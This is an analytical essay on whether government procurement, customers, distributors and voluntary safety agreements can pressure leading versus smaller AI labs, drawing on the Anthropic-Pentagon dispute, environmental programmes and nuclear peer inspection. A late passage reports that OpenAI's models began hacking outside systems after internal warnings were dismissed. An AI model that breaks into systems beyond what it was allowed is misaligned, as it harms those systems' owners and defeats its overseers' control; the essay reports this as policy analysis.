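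Refusing also had a commercial benefit. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and some ChatGPT users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Anthropic could not have counted on this, and new consumer subscriptions may not have made up for lost business contracts, but they offset some of the loss. A little-known start-up would probably not have received the same attention.

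Google turned down military work before Anthropic did. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The same year it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Like Anthropic, Google was rich enough to give up government money when people inside the company objected. But it still wanted government work later. It won a share of another military cloud contract in 2022, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons.

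### Could the Pentagon do without Anthropic?

A threat to withdraw business is more credible when the buyer has good alternatives. In early 2026 the Pentagon's alternatives looked poor. Insiders told Axios that rival models might need months to come close to Claude for military use, and some officials privately wanted to keep it. If an agency can get the best model from only one lab, it may hesitate to exclude that lab for failing a safety condition. It would lose much less by excluding a small lab whose models it can easily replace. This is another reason to expect procurement conditions to bind small labs more, separate from how much each lab needs the money.

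The Pentagon accepted the drawbacks of replacing Claude and did so fairly quickly. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the failed negotiations, so he had good reason to describe the change as a success.

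He said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it can drop any one of them with less disruption. Having several suppliers would also help a future administration attach safety conditions to its contracts. OpenAI would find it harder to refuse an audit if Google and xAI had already agreed to one.

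### Government work at other companies

OpenAI seems to depend on the American government about as little as Anthropic did. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over about a year, or 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. It has presumably gained military business since Anthropic's exclusion, but its total revenue has also grown.

Google gets an even smaller share of its revenue from government. Alphabet does not report government sales separately, but the 2022 military cloud contract indicates their scale. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle compete for up to $9 billion in orders under that contract by 2028. If Google won the full $9 billion, it would receive about $1.6 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Google also sells to civilian agencies, American states and foreign governments, so its total share from government is higher.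 It would still need much more of this work before governments became as important to it as advertisers.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is an exception among the rich companies. It said in its share prospectus that good relationships with US agencies are crucial to its business, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Musk said in June 2025 that he expected SpaceX to earn about $15.5 billion that year, including $1.1 billion, or 7 percent, from NASA. That share doesn't include military launches. A government that wanted to influence xAI could threaten SpaceX's rocket contracts, which matter far more to the company than government payments for Grok. A company's dependence on government reflects its line of business as well as its size.

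Some smaller AI companies depend on government for most of their income. Palantir earned 55 percent of its $2.9 billion revenue from governments in 2024. BigBear.ai, which had revenue of $158 million that year, sells mainly to defence and security agencies. In August 2025 it cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $160 million to at most $140 million, largely because of disruption to US Army programmes. An agency could get either company to accept quite demanding conditions.

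But neither company trains models that compete with the leading labs', so neither has much frontier development to slow down. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, including Claude until the Pentagon made it switch. A safety condition on Palantir's contracts would mainly affect which models it bought. If enough contractors had to buy from labs with outside audits, the condition would indirectly affect the leading labs, as the ban on Claude did.

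Mistral is a better example of a marginal lab, since it trains its own general-purpose models and has an agreement to supply the French armed forces. In February 2026 its annualized revenue was about $400 million. A contract like Anthropic's, worth up to $100 million a year, would have increased that by as much as a quarter. The same contract equals at most about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Both labs would probably publish a safety plan to keep such a contract, but only Mistral would have to think hard before refusing a more demanding condition.

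### Labs that sell nothing to government

Many small developers have no government contracts to lose. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found in 2024, raised $2 billion in April 2025 without having a product to sell. Midjourney makes image-generating models and earns its money from subscriptions. A procurement condition matters to such labs only if they want government customers and think they could win them.

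Selling to the government can be expensive. The US government generally requires cloud services that handle its data to pass a security review called FedRAMP, which has often taken a year or more and cost over $1 million. Google can spread that cost over many agencies and products. For a start-up hoping for one $500,000 contract, the review alone would cost more than the contract is worth, and an added safety audit would make government work even less attractive. Some start-ups avoid the full cost by selling through a larger company that has already passed, but they then depend on both that company and the agency.

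The American government may have less leverage over foreign developers. Several federal agencies banned the Chinese lab DeepSeek's app from their devices in 2025, so the government has no purchases left to withhold from it. China's government could attach conditions to its own purchases, but a common standard would then require the two governments to agree.

Anthropic needs government contracts less than Mistral does, but the leading labs don't need them less than Safe Superintelligence does. A small lab with a few large government customers may accept almost any condition they set. A lab with patient investors and no product can ignore procurement until its money runs out, because private investment gives it much the same freedom that revenue gives a leader.

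## How much do the leading labs need partners and customers?

A lab can run on investors' money for a while without customers, but not if it owes its suppliers $70 billion a year. Anthropic gets about four fifths of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave at short notice. It needs customers far more than a start-up with nothing to sell, so the premise that frontier leaders need partners and customers less than other labs do is wrong for Anthropic. But businesses mostly reward reliability and security, which a lab can improve without slowing its frontier development.

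### Distributors

Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where it appears beside other labs' models. A company with an Amazon account can add Claude to its existing bill. The share of Anthropic's revenue coming through Amazon and Google rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put the share from cloud marketplaces at 48 percent for the first half of 2026. Government sales, by comparison, were about 4 percent of revenue before the Pentagon dispute.

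Losing a marketplace would hurt less than these figures suggest, because some customers would buy from Anthropic directly. If the 48 percent share held in the third quarter, marketplaces brought in about $8.2 billion. If all of them dropped Claude for three months, Anthropic would have to lose about 42 percent of that business to match the $3.4 billion in sales that a three-month delay might cost.

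The marketplaces have little reason to make such a threat. Amazon and Google earn a fee on each sale and own part of Anthropic, so carrying it out would reduce both their fees and the value of their stakes. They could more easily require an outside audit of every model they list, and Anthropic would probably agree because an audit costs it little. Mistral and Cohere sell through some of the same marketplaces and have fewer salespeople of their own, so they would find the requirement harder to refuse.

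Device makers have already imposed conditions on leading labs. When Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, OpenAI agreed not to store requests from people who used it without a ChatGPT account. Apple reportedly paid OpenAI nothing, so OpenAI seems to have accepted the privacy rule just to reach Apple's users. In January 2026 Apple chose to base its next models on Google's Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's revenue, so Google could do without the money, but it would lose a place on more than two billion devices.

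### Customers who can leave

Businesses paying by usage brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, as Kahn reported from the prospectus. Much of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of revenue, or about $550 million. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, repeats some investors' guess that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that also offer models from OpenAI and Google. If the guess is right, either could send much of its work to a rival simply by changing the model it recommends. A company that has built Claude into its own systems would pay more to switch.

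Business customers move between labs. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By June, some companies were worrying about how much they spent on Claude. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Customers who save so little are more likely to ask a lab for a lower price than for a safety plan.

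A single customer still has more influence over a small lab. In the earlier example, a bank paying $50 million a year would provide a quarter of the small lab's revenue but only 0.1 percent of the large lab's. The small lab might well accept a three-month delay, which costs it $10 million, to keep the bank. The large lab would not accept a delay that cost it $4 billion to keep a customer of that size. The large lab depends heavily on its customers as a group, but they could use that dependence only if they agreed on a demand.

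Google and Meta can reach billions of people without a distributor because they can put their models into their own products, such as Google Search and WhatsApp. Advertising provides most of their revenue, so a business that stops buying access to Gemini has little effect on Google. OpenAI depends on business customers more than Google does but less than Anthropic does. In October 2024 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that consumer subscriptions provided about three quarters of its revenue. Subscribers can cancel any month, as some did over the Pentagon deal, but millions of them would struggle to agree on a safety condition and check that OpenAI met it.

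Customers can influence Anthropic but not Safe Superintelligence, which is much smaller but sells nothing. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, so it is exposed to customer pressure in the same way as Anthropic and has less money to fall back on.

### What other labs can withhold

Labs can also share safety research and warnings with some competitors and not others. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

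Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors who work with several companies would also pass on lessons from the most advanced systems to developers whose weaker models may later face the same risks. The leading labs would often supply this information to smaller ones, since they encounter new problems first.

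Leaders could still value the warnings more in dollars. Suppose attackers invent 100 new techniques in a year. A large lab would discover 60 of them unaided because it has so many users, while a small lab would discover 5. Sharing gives the large lab 40 extra warnings and the small lab 95. If the damage from each attack is proportional to revenue, and the large lab has 250 times the small lab's revenue, as in the earlier example, its 40 warnings are worth about 105 times as much as the small lab's 95. Relative to revenue, however, the small lab gains more than twice as much.

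These warnings would do little to compensate a large lab for a delay. The large lab needed $3 billion to accept one, so each of its 40 warnings would have to be worth $75 million. The labs would also be reluctant to stop warning a careless lab about new attacks, because that lab's models would become easier to misuse and the public would bear much of the harm. A union doesn't face this problem when it denies legal help to a non-member, since doing so does not make the factory more dangerous for everyone else.

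### Will customers pay for a safer model?

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, customers reward safety even though the lab itself pays nothing for accidents. Suppose the provider's customers are competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains over its access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. Its cost per sale is

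a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The agency would still pay *a* with a perfectly trained model, while *b* sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training. A larger *β* means that this extra cost falls faster as the data grows. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data helps an agency less than the agency's own.

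Each agency has a target for the total in the brackets and adds enough data to reach it. If the provider does more, the agencies add less data, but the total does not fall. Competition raises the target above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency whose accidents cost less can take customers from its rivals. With five agencies, a similarity of 0.5 between their services on a scale from 0 to 1, and *β* equal to 1, the target is about 53 percent above that level under the formulas.

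The provider may do too little safety training. It can charge more for a safer model, but the agencies keep some of the gain. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half. With *ρ* at 0.5, it then uses about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit, provided the agencies still do some training themselves. Customers also have a collective-action problem. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates its own fee, and these separate deals do not give the provider enough in return for training that helps them all.

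The provider's investment generally rises with the number of agencies it serves, because the same training improves the AI model for all of them. The theoretical model has only one main provider, so it does not directly compare large and small labs. Still, it suggests that having many customers gives a lab a stronger reason to invest in safety, which is the reverse of the premise.

The result applies only to everyday failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, not to catastrophes. In the model, more safety data never makes the product less useful, and no rival lab can overtake the provider while it trains. A leader could respond to every incentive in the model by buying more data, without delaying anything.

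### Who would ask for an audit?

A travel agency can count complaints about its chatbot, but it cannot easily check whether a lab protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors with access to confidential information could check this for many buyers at once. A bank that chose an audited model would spend less on its own checks, and if the model caused harm, the bank could use the audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Investors would learn more about the risk of an expensive accident. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, which would give businesses a reason to avoid labs that had not been audited.

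This demand depends on buyers trusting the audits and knowing who pays for an accident. Without credible audits, a careless lab can make the same promises as a careful one and spend less on keeping them. A business that assumes its ordinary insurance covers AI has little reason to ask for an audit. Clear exclusions in the policy would show the business which AI risks are uninsured.

Private demand would not reach some of the most important labs. Brundage and colleagues note that Safe Superintelligence does not prioritize business customers or even releasing products. They also question how much markets can discipline companies that may be years from making a profit, and some labs may gain in the short term by cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the risks of using AI better than the risks of developing frontier models.

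A leading lab with many business customers could hardly ignore a widespread demand for audits. But customers care most about the product they buy, and a lab can run a more dangerous model internally for months before selling it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover such internal use. A customer such as a bank has less reason to insist on this coverage, unless an accident inside the lab could interrupt the bank's service or expose its data.

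### When customers dislike a safety rule

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a safety measure that risked annoying its customers. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep all inputs and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. The rule applied on every platform, including to organisations with agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data.

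Anthropic announced a replacement on September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect. It worked on the new system with more than 100 customers and its three cloud partners, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). The system stores the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring there. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models with no retention. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep the records on their own servers.

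This is good evidence that customers can change a leader's behaviour, though in this case they weakened a safeguard, at least temporarily. The final system may detect misuse almost as well as the original rule. Customers also have a reason to want monitoring, since some of the misuse Anthropic found involved attackers using stolen customer credentials. But many customers evidently cared more about keeping their data private than about helping Anthropic catch other people's misuse.

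Mowshowitz thinks the retention rule was one reason Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. He also blames several unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. These causes are hard to separate, but if he is even partly right about the models, customers react quickly when a lab's products fall behind. That makes a delay more expensive for a leader that depends on them.

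Few businesses would demand a delay themselves, since they would have to wait for a better product. It would take $3 billion to move the large lab in the earlier example, so about 60 customers who each pay $50 million a year would have to threaten to leave together for a year. Each would be tempted to stay if the new model was good.

Longer contracts could let a lab delay a model with less fear of losing customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. Customers who owe a minimum cannot all leave as soon as a rival releases a better model. At the end of June, however, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

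## When safety programmes reward joining, do small or large firms join?

Customers seldom ask a lab to slow down, but governments and industry bodies have often asked firms to join voluntary safety programmes. Researchers who studied other industries mostly found that large firms were more likely to join than small ones, and the leading AI labs have signed most of the agreements that governments have offered them. This contradicts a simple reading of the claim that selective incentives bind marginal labs more, on which large firms would stay out because they can do without the rewards. But most of the AI agreements ask for documents and audits rather than restraint, and firms in other industries sometimes joined without changing much.

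### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked manufacturers to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Firms that joined got public recognition and technical advice. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains that the EPA did not offer participants looser oversight, and that firms could break their pledges without legal consequences. More than 1,200 firms joined, according to Innes and Sam (2008).

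Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, estimated how an eligible firm's probability of joining the EPA's voluntary programme varied with its size, releases and industry. Large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to join. Participation was also higher in industries that advertise heavily, which suggests that firms valued the publicity. Part of the size effect may reflect how the EPA recruited, since it wrote first to about 600 companies with the largest releases and only later to thousands of smaller ones.

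Innes and Sam found that firms in states with more environmentalists were more likely to join. They also found that inspectors visited participants less often after they joined, contrary to what the EPA had said about its oversight. If they are right, fewer inspections were an unofficial selective incentive, and companies with many plants would have gained the most.

Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied 123 chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. They estimated how likely each company was to join, and used that estimate to separate the programme's effect from other differences between participants and non-participants. They found that joining cut a company's releases of the targeted chemicals by about 28 percent. It also lowered the company's current return on investment, although investors seemed to expect higher profits in the long run. On this account, large firms accepted lower current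 returns in exchange for recognition and an easier relationship with regulators, which is good evidence against the idea that such rewards move only small firms.

Later researchers doubted that the programme caused the cuts. One reason for caution is that cuts were measured from 1988, so they could include reductions made before a plant joined. A plant that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 tonnes when it joined in 1991 and 50 tonnes in 1995 would meet the target, but it would have made three fifths of the cut before joining. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used emissions data from 1991 to 1995 to compare participating and non-participating plants whose parent companies had all committed to the programme. This comparison largely removes the effect of incentives that operate on the parent company. They found little sign that participation itself reduced emissions.

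McGuire, Hoang and Prakash viewed the programme more favourably in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*. They found that it could lead firms to adopt more measures against pollution, and that some of the increase lasted after the programme ended. But the EPA set targets for results and let each firm choose its method, which can lead participants to concentrate on less desirable ways of meeting the target.

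### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Five years later the industry's main American trade association made a code called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution, but during the 1990s the association did not require outside audits and expelled nobody for breaking the code.

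In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with non-members' in a sample of about 3,600 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting emissions for toxicity and plant size. Larger companies, better-known companies and heavier polluters were more likely to be members, but members improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

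ISO 14001, an international standard first published in 1996, produced better results. It describes how an organisation should manage its effects on the environment, for example by setting targets, training staff and keeping records, but it does not limit pollution. An outside auditor checks the system and can refuse a certificate. Larger facilities are generally more likely to seek certification.

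Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of the standard in 2005. In one, of more than 3,700 American facilities, they found that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of environmental regulations. In the other, of more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act as major sources of pollution, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. They tried to account for the possibility that well-run facilities were more likely to seek certification, though no statistical method can fully correct for this.

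Potoski and Prakash classify voluntary programmes by how they check their members. Programmes with "strong swords" combine outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. ISO 14001 has only the audits, a "weak sword", and Responsible Care had none of the three when King and Lenox studied it. The two programmes also differ in other ways, so audits may not fully explain why ISO 14001 worked better.

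Researchers have studied who joins such programmes more thoroughly than what firms do after joining. In their study of WasteWise, an EPA programme for reducing solid waste, Delmas and Keller (2005) noted that there was little research on whether participants meet a programme's requirements.

### Why large firms join

Large firms are more visible. *Moving Beyond Profit*, a review of research on how businesses manage their effects on the environment, suggests that small and medium-sized companies may lack incentives to volunteer if outsiders pay them little attention. A well-known company can lose customers over a polluted river and can advertise an EPA award, while a small supplier of industrial solvents may have no customers who have heard of the programme.

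The review adds that larger companies may have more resources for voluntary work. They can also spread its fixed costs over more sales. As in the earlier algebra, if the benefit also grows with a firm's revenue, only firms above a certain size gain by joining. Large firms' decision to join 33/50 fits this version of the argument well but contradicts the simple one.

Regulatory attention also gives large firms more reason to join. Khanna and Damon found that companies joined 33/50 partly to avoid liability and the cost of mandatory rules. A large polluter has more to lose from a new law than a small one does, and officials usually know its name. It also has more reason to protect the industry's reputation, because another accident like Bhopal would hurt the biggest companies most. Small companies can benefit from the better reputation without joining, which resembles what Olson called the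 exploitation of the great by the small.

None of these programmes closely resembles a delay at an AI lab. A manufacturer that replaces a toxic solvent has to pay for new equipment but can keep selling the same product. An AI lab that holds back a model for three months may lose customers to a competitor. We should therefore expect large firms to be more willing to cut toxic releases than to give up a lead.

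### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators did hold large companies to a standard that could be very expensive. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that neither direct regulation nor insurance had prevented the accident. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team rates the plant, and INPO privately shares the ratings with the heads of all member companies, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face the others.

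The political scientist Joseph Rees described how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). One of his main cases is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, a large utility. INPO criticised its management for years with little success. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the company to shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management had failed, and the chairman and the president soon left. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

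INPO depended on conditions that the AI industry mostly lacks. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it, and the industry's mutual insurer requires membership. If peer pressure failed, the federal regulator could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. When INPO was founded, most operators were local monopolies whose customers could not switch to another utility. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric a great deal of money but did not help a competitor take over its market. Operators could therefore show each other their mistakes without giving away much of commercial value.

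The operators also knew that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. AI labs face some of the same danger, since a serious accident at one lab could lead to strict laws for all. But a lab might also hope to win customers from a competitor that had an accident.

### Four AI agreements

AI companies have had several chances to join voluntary programmes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, and French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on November 9.

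| Agreement | What companies agree to | Benefit offered | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also risk assessment and incident reports | A simpler way to show compliance with EU law | The Commission's AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | Fines for breaking the law, whether or not the company signed |
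| Frontier Model Forum | Joint work on safety and sharing of information | Access to that work and to members' warnings | No government oversight | None in law |
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside audits and a board committee | None stated | An outside auditor that the company engages | None announced |
| Paris Call | Disclosure of risks, the means to shut down a model, and work on sharing warnings | None stated | Outside evaluation where "appropriate" | None stated |

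The EU code comes closest to offering a selective incentive. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, but those that sign have an easier way to show they comply, and the Commission has to take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, that would be roughly $6 billion.

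The code's safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below that level. Many of the roughly two dozen original signers were small companies that train no models that large, so signing the safety chapter required little of them.

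The chapter requires more of a leading lab. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for the code, describes a commitment to decide who oversees serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The lab must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Elsewhere in the code, signers promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. That could require a delay, but each company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

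The White House accord has four layers, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies must monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no way of enforcing it. The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

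LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the government has since given the companies until December 31, 2026, to have their internal teams and outside evaluators in place, and until January 31, 2027, for their controls and board committees. Nobody outside the government seems to know what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines.

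In the Paris Call, developers promise to implement ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but the agreement doesn't specify when to use them. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety but offers none. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the agreement for lacking teeth.

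The next table lists some of the companies that signed or stayed out. For the EU code, it uses the Commission's list from August 2025.

| Company | EU code | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | No | Yes | No |
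| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No |

Nvidia was the sixth company to sign the White House accord. The Dutch government's list for the Paris Call has nine companies and nine countries. The companies not in the table are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia, all far smaller than the leading labs. Stanciuc counts ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, but only six countries.

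Meta declined to sign the EU code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it objected to the parts on copyright and to rules it considered harmful to innovation. Both companies still have to follow the Act, and xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the chapters it didn't sign.

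Labs still receive invitations to join new safety programmes. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse writes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

### What the signatures tell us

The leaders do join voluntary programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI joined all four in the table, and Google joined three. But membership partly reflects whom the organisers invited. The White House accord came out of a meeting between Trump and the heads of a few very large companies, so Cohere and Mistral could hardly have signed it. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers of frontier models. Thomas points out that it also lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

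The EU code and the Paris Call were open to smaller developers, and many signed. Six of the nine companies on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories are small compared with Anthropic, and Google, Meta and xAI are not on it. This pattern looks more like what the claim predicts, but companies lose no benefit by staying out of the Paris Call, so its rewards can't explain the pattern. Politics probably explains why Mistral and Hugging Face signed better than size does, since both have offices in Paris and Macron has supported Mistral for years.

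Comparing the EU code with the Paris Call gives some evidence that large companies respond to selective incentives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole EU code and xAI signed part of it, but of these four, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. Signing the code commits a company to more, but it also brings a benefit that is worth more when the company's possible fine is larger. The evidence is weak because the two agreements came more than a year apart and under different governments.

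Signing also correlates with who owns compute. Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their compute, signed every agreement. Google, Meta and xAI, which own large data centres, each stayed out of at least one. Companies that depend more on others may have more reason to appear cooperative. But with only five companies, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI may also have signed because they have presented themselves as concerned with safety since they were founded.

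Most of these agreements required little change from the leaders. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies already followed several of the practices in the accord, so those parts did not bind them. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei used the same words.

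Even a much larger safety effort might not make up for the lack of a limit on capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that three racing labs that each spend 5 percent of their compute on safety research face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the takeoff period. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent lowers the chance to 53.6 percent, while a common rule on the share of compute for capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. Both results depend on the assumed 75 percent. The White House accord would have to do far more than add an auditor to achieve even the smaller reduction.

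Labs have also broken or neglected earlier promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures matched the commitments they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting models from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores measure only what companies disclosed, so they may be too low for companies that keep their security measures secret.

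At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a plan for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. Large companies have kept this promise more reliably than smaller ones. By March 2025, the research organisation METR counted 12 companies with published plans, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and China's Zhipu were among those that had not published one, but so were two large companies, IBM and Samsung. Writing a plan has a high fixed cost, so we expect big labs to find this promise easier to keep.

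But a company that publishes a plan may still act carelessly. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had by then helped found the Frontier Model Forum and signed the EU code. These commitments did not prevent the failure, though OpenAI's conduct might have been worse without them.

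### Telling the two readings apart

Leaders may sign because the rewards influence them, or because signing requires almost nothing beyond what they would do anyway. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare a lab's behaviour with what it would have done without signing. Suppose signers of the White House accord increase the average time for outside testing from four weeks to seven, while similar labs that did not sign go from four to six. The accord would then explain at most about one of the three extra weeks. The comparison would be rough because very few labs resemble the six signers.

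The accord's deadlines will provide some evidence of whether it changes what companies do. If a company had no independent board committee in September 2026 and sets one up just before January 31, the accord probably influenced it. If the company already had one, its compliance isn't evidence of the accord's influence. The same applies to outside evaluators, though a researcher would also want to know whether any evaluator caused a lab to change or postpone a release.

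xAI's decision to sign only one chapter of the EU code allows a comparison within a single company, similar to the one Vidovic and Khanna made among plants. If xAI did better on safety than on transparency and copyright, compared with how labs that signed everything did on each, signing might have made a difference. xAI may simply have signed the chapter it already intended to follow, however, so its conduct before August 2025 matters as well.

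A more direct test would keep the reward fixed and make the condition harder. A government could offer labs the same benefit first for publishing a safety plan, then for an outside audit, and finally for a three-month delay. If the claim is right, most labs would publish a plan, but the leaders would drop out before the smaller labs as the conditions got harder. If the leaders also accepted the delay, and would not have delayed without the reward, the claim would be wrong for a benefit of that size.

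Withdrawing the reward would also be informative, but the result could mislead. If a lab returned to shorter tests as soon as it lost the reward, the reward had clearly been binding. If the lab kept the longer tests, it might never have needed the reward, or it might have built up staff and habits that outlasted it. McGuire and colleagues found such a lasting effect after 33/50.

One American programme already comes close to asking for a delay. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release (Newsday, 2026). Participation is voluntary. A list of participants would not show whether labs had accepted a delay, because a lab that submits its model while still preparing the launch loses no time. A researcher would also need to know when the lab would otherwise have released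 the model, and whether it was already using the model internally during that month.

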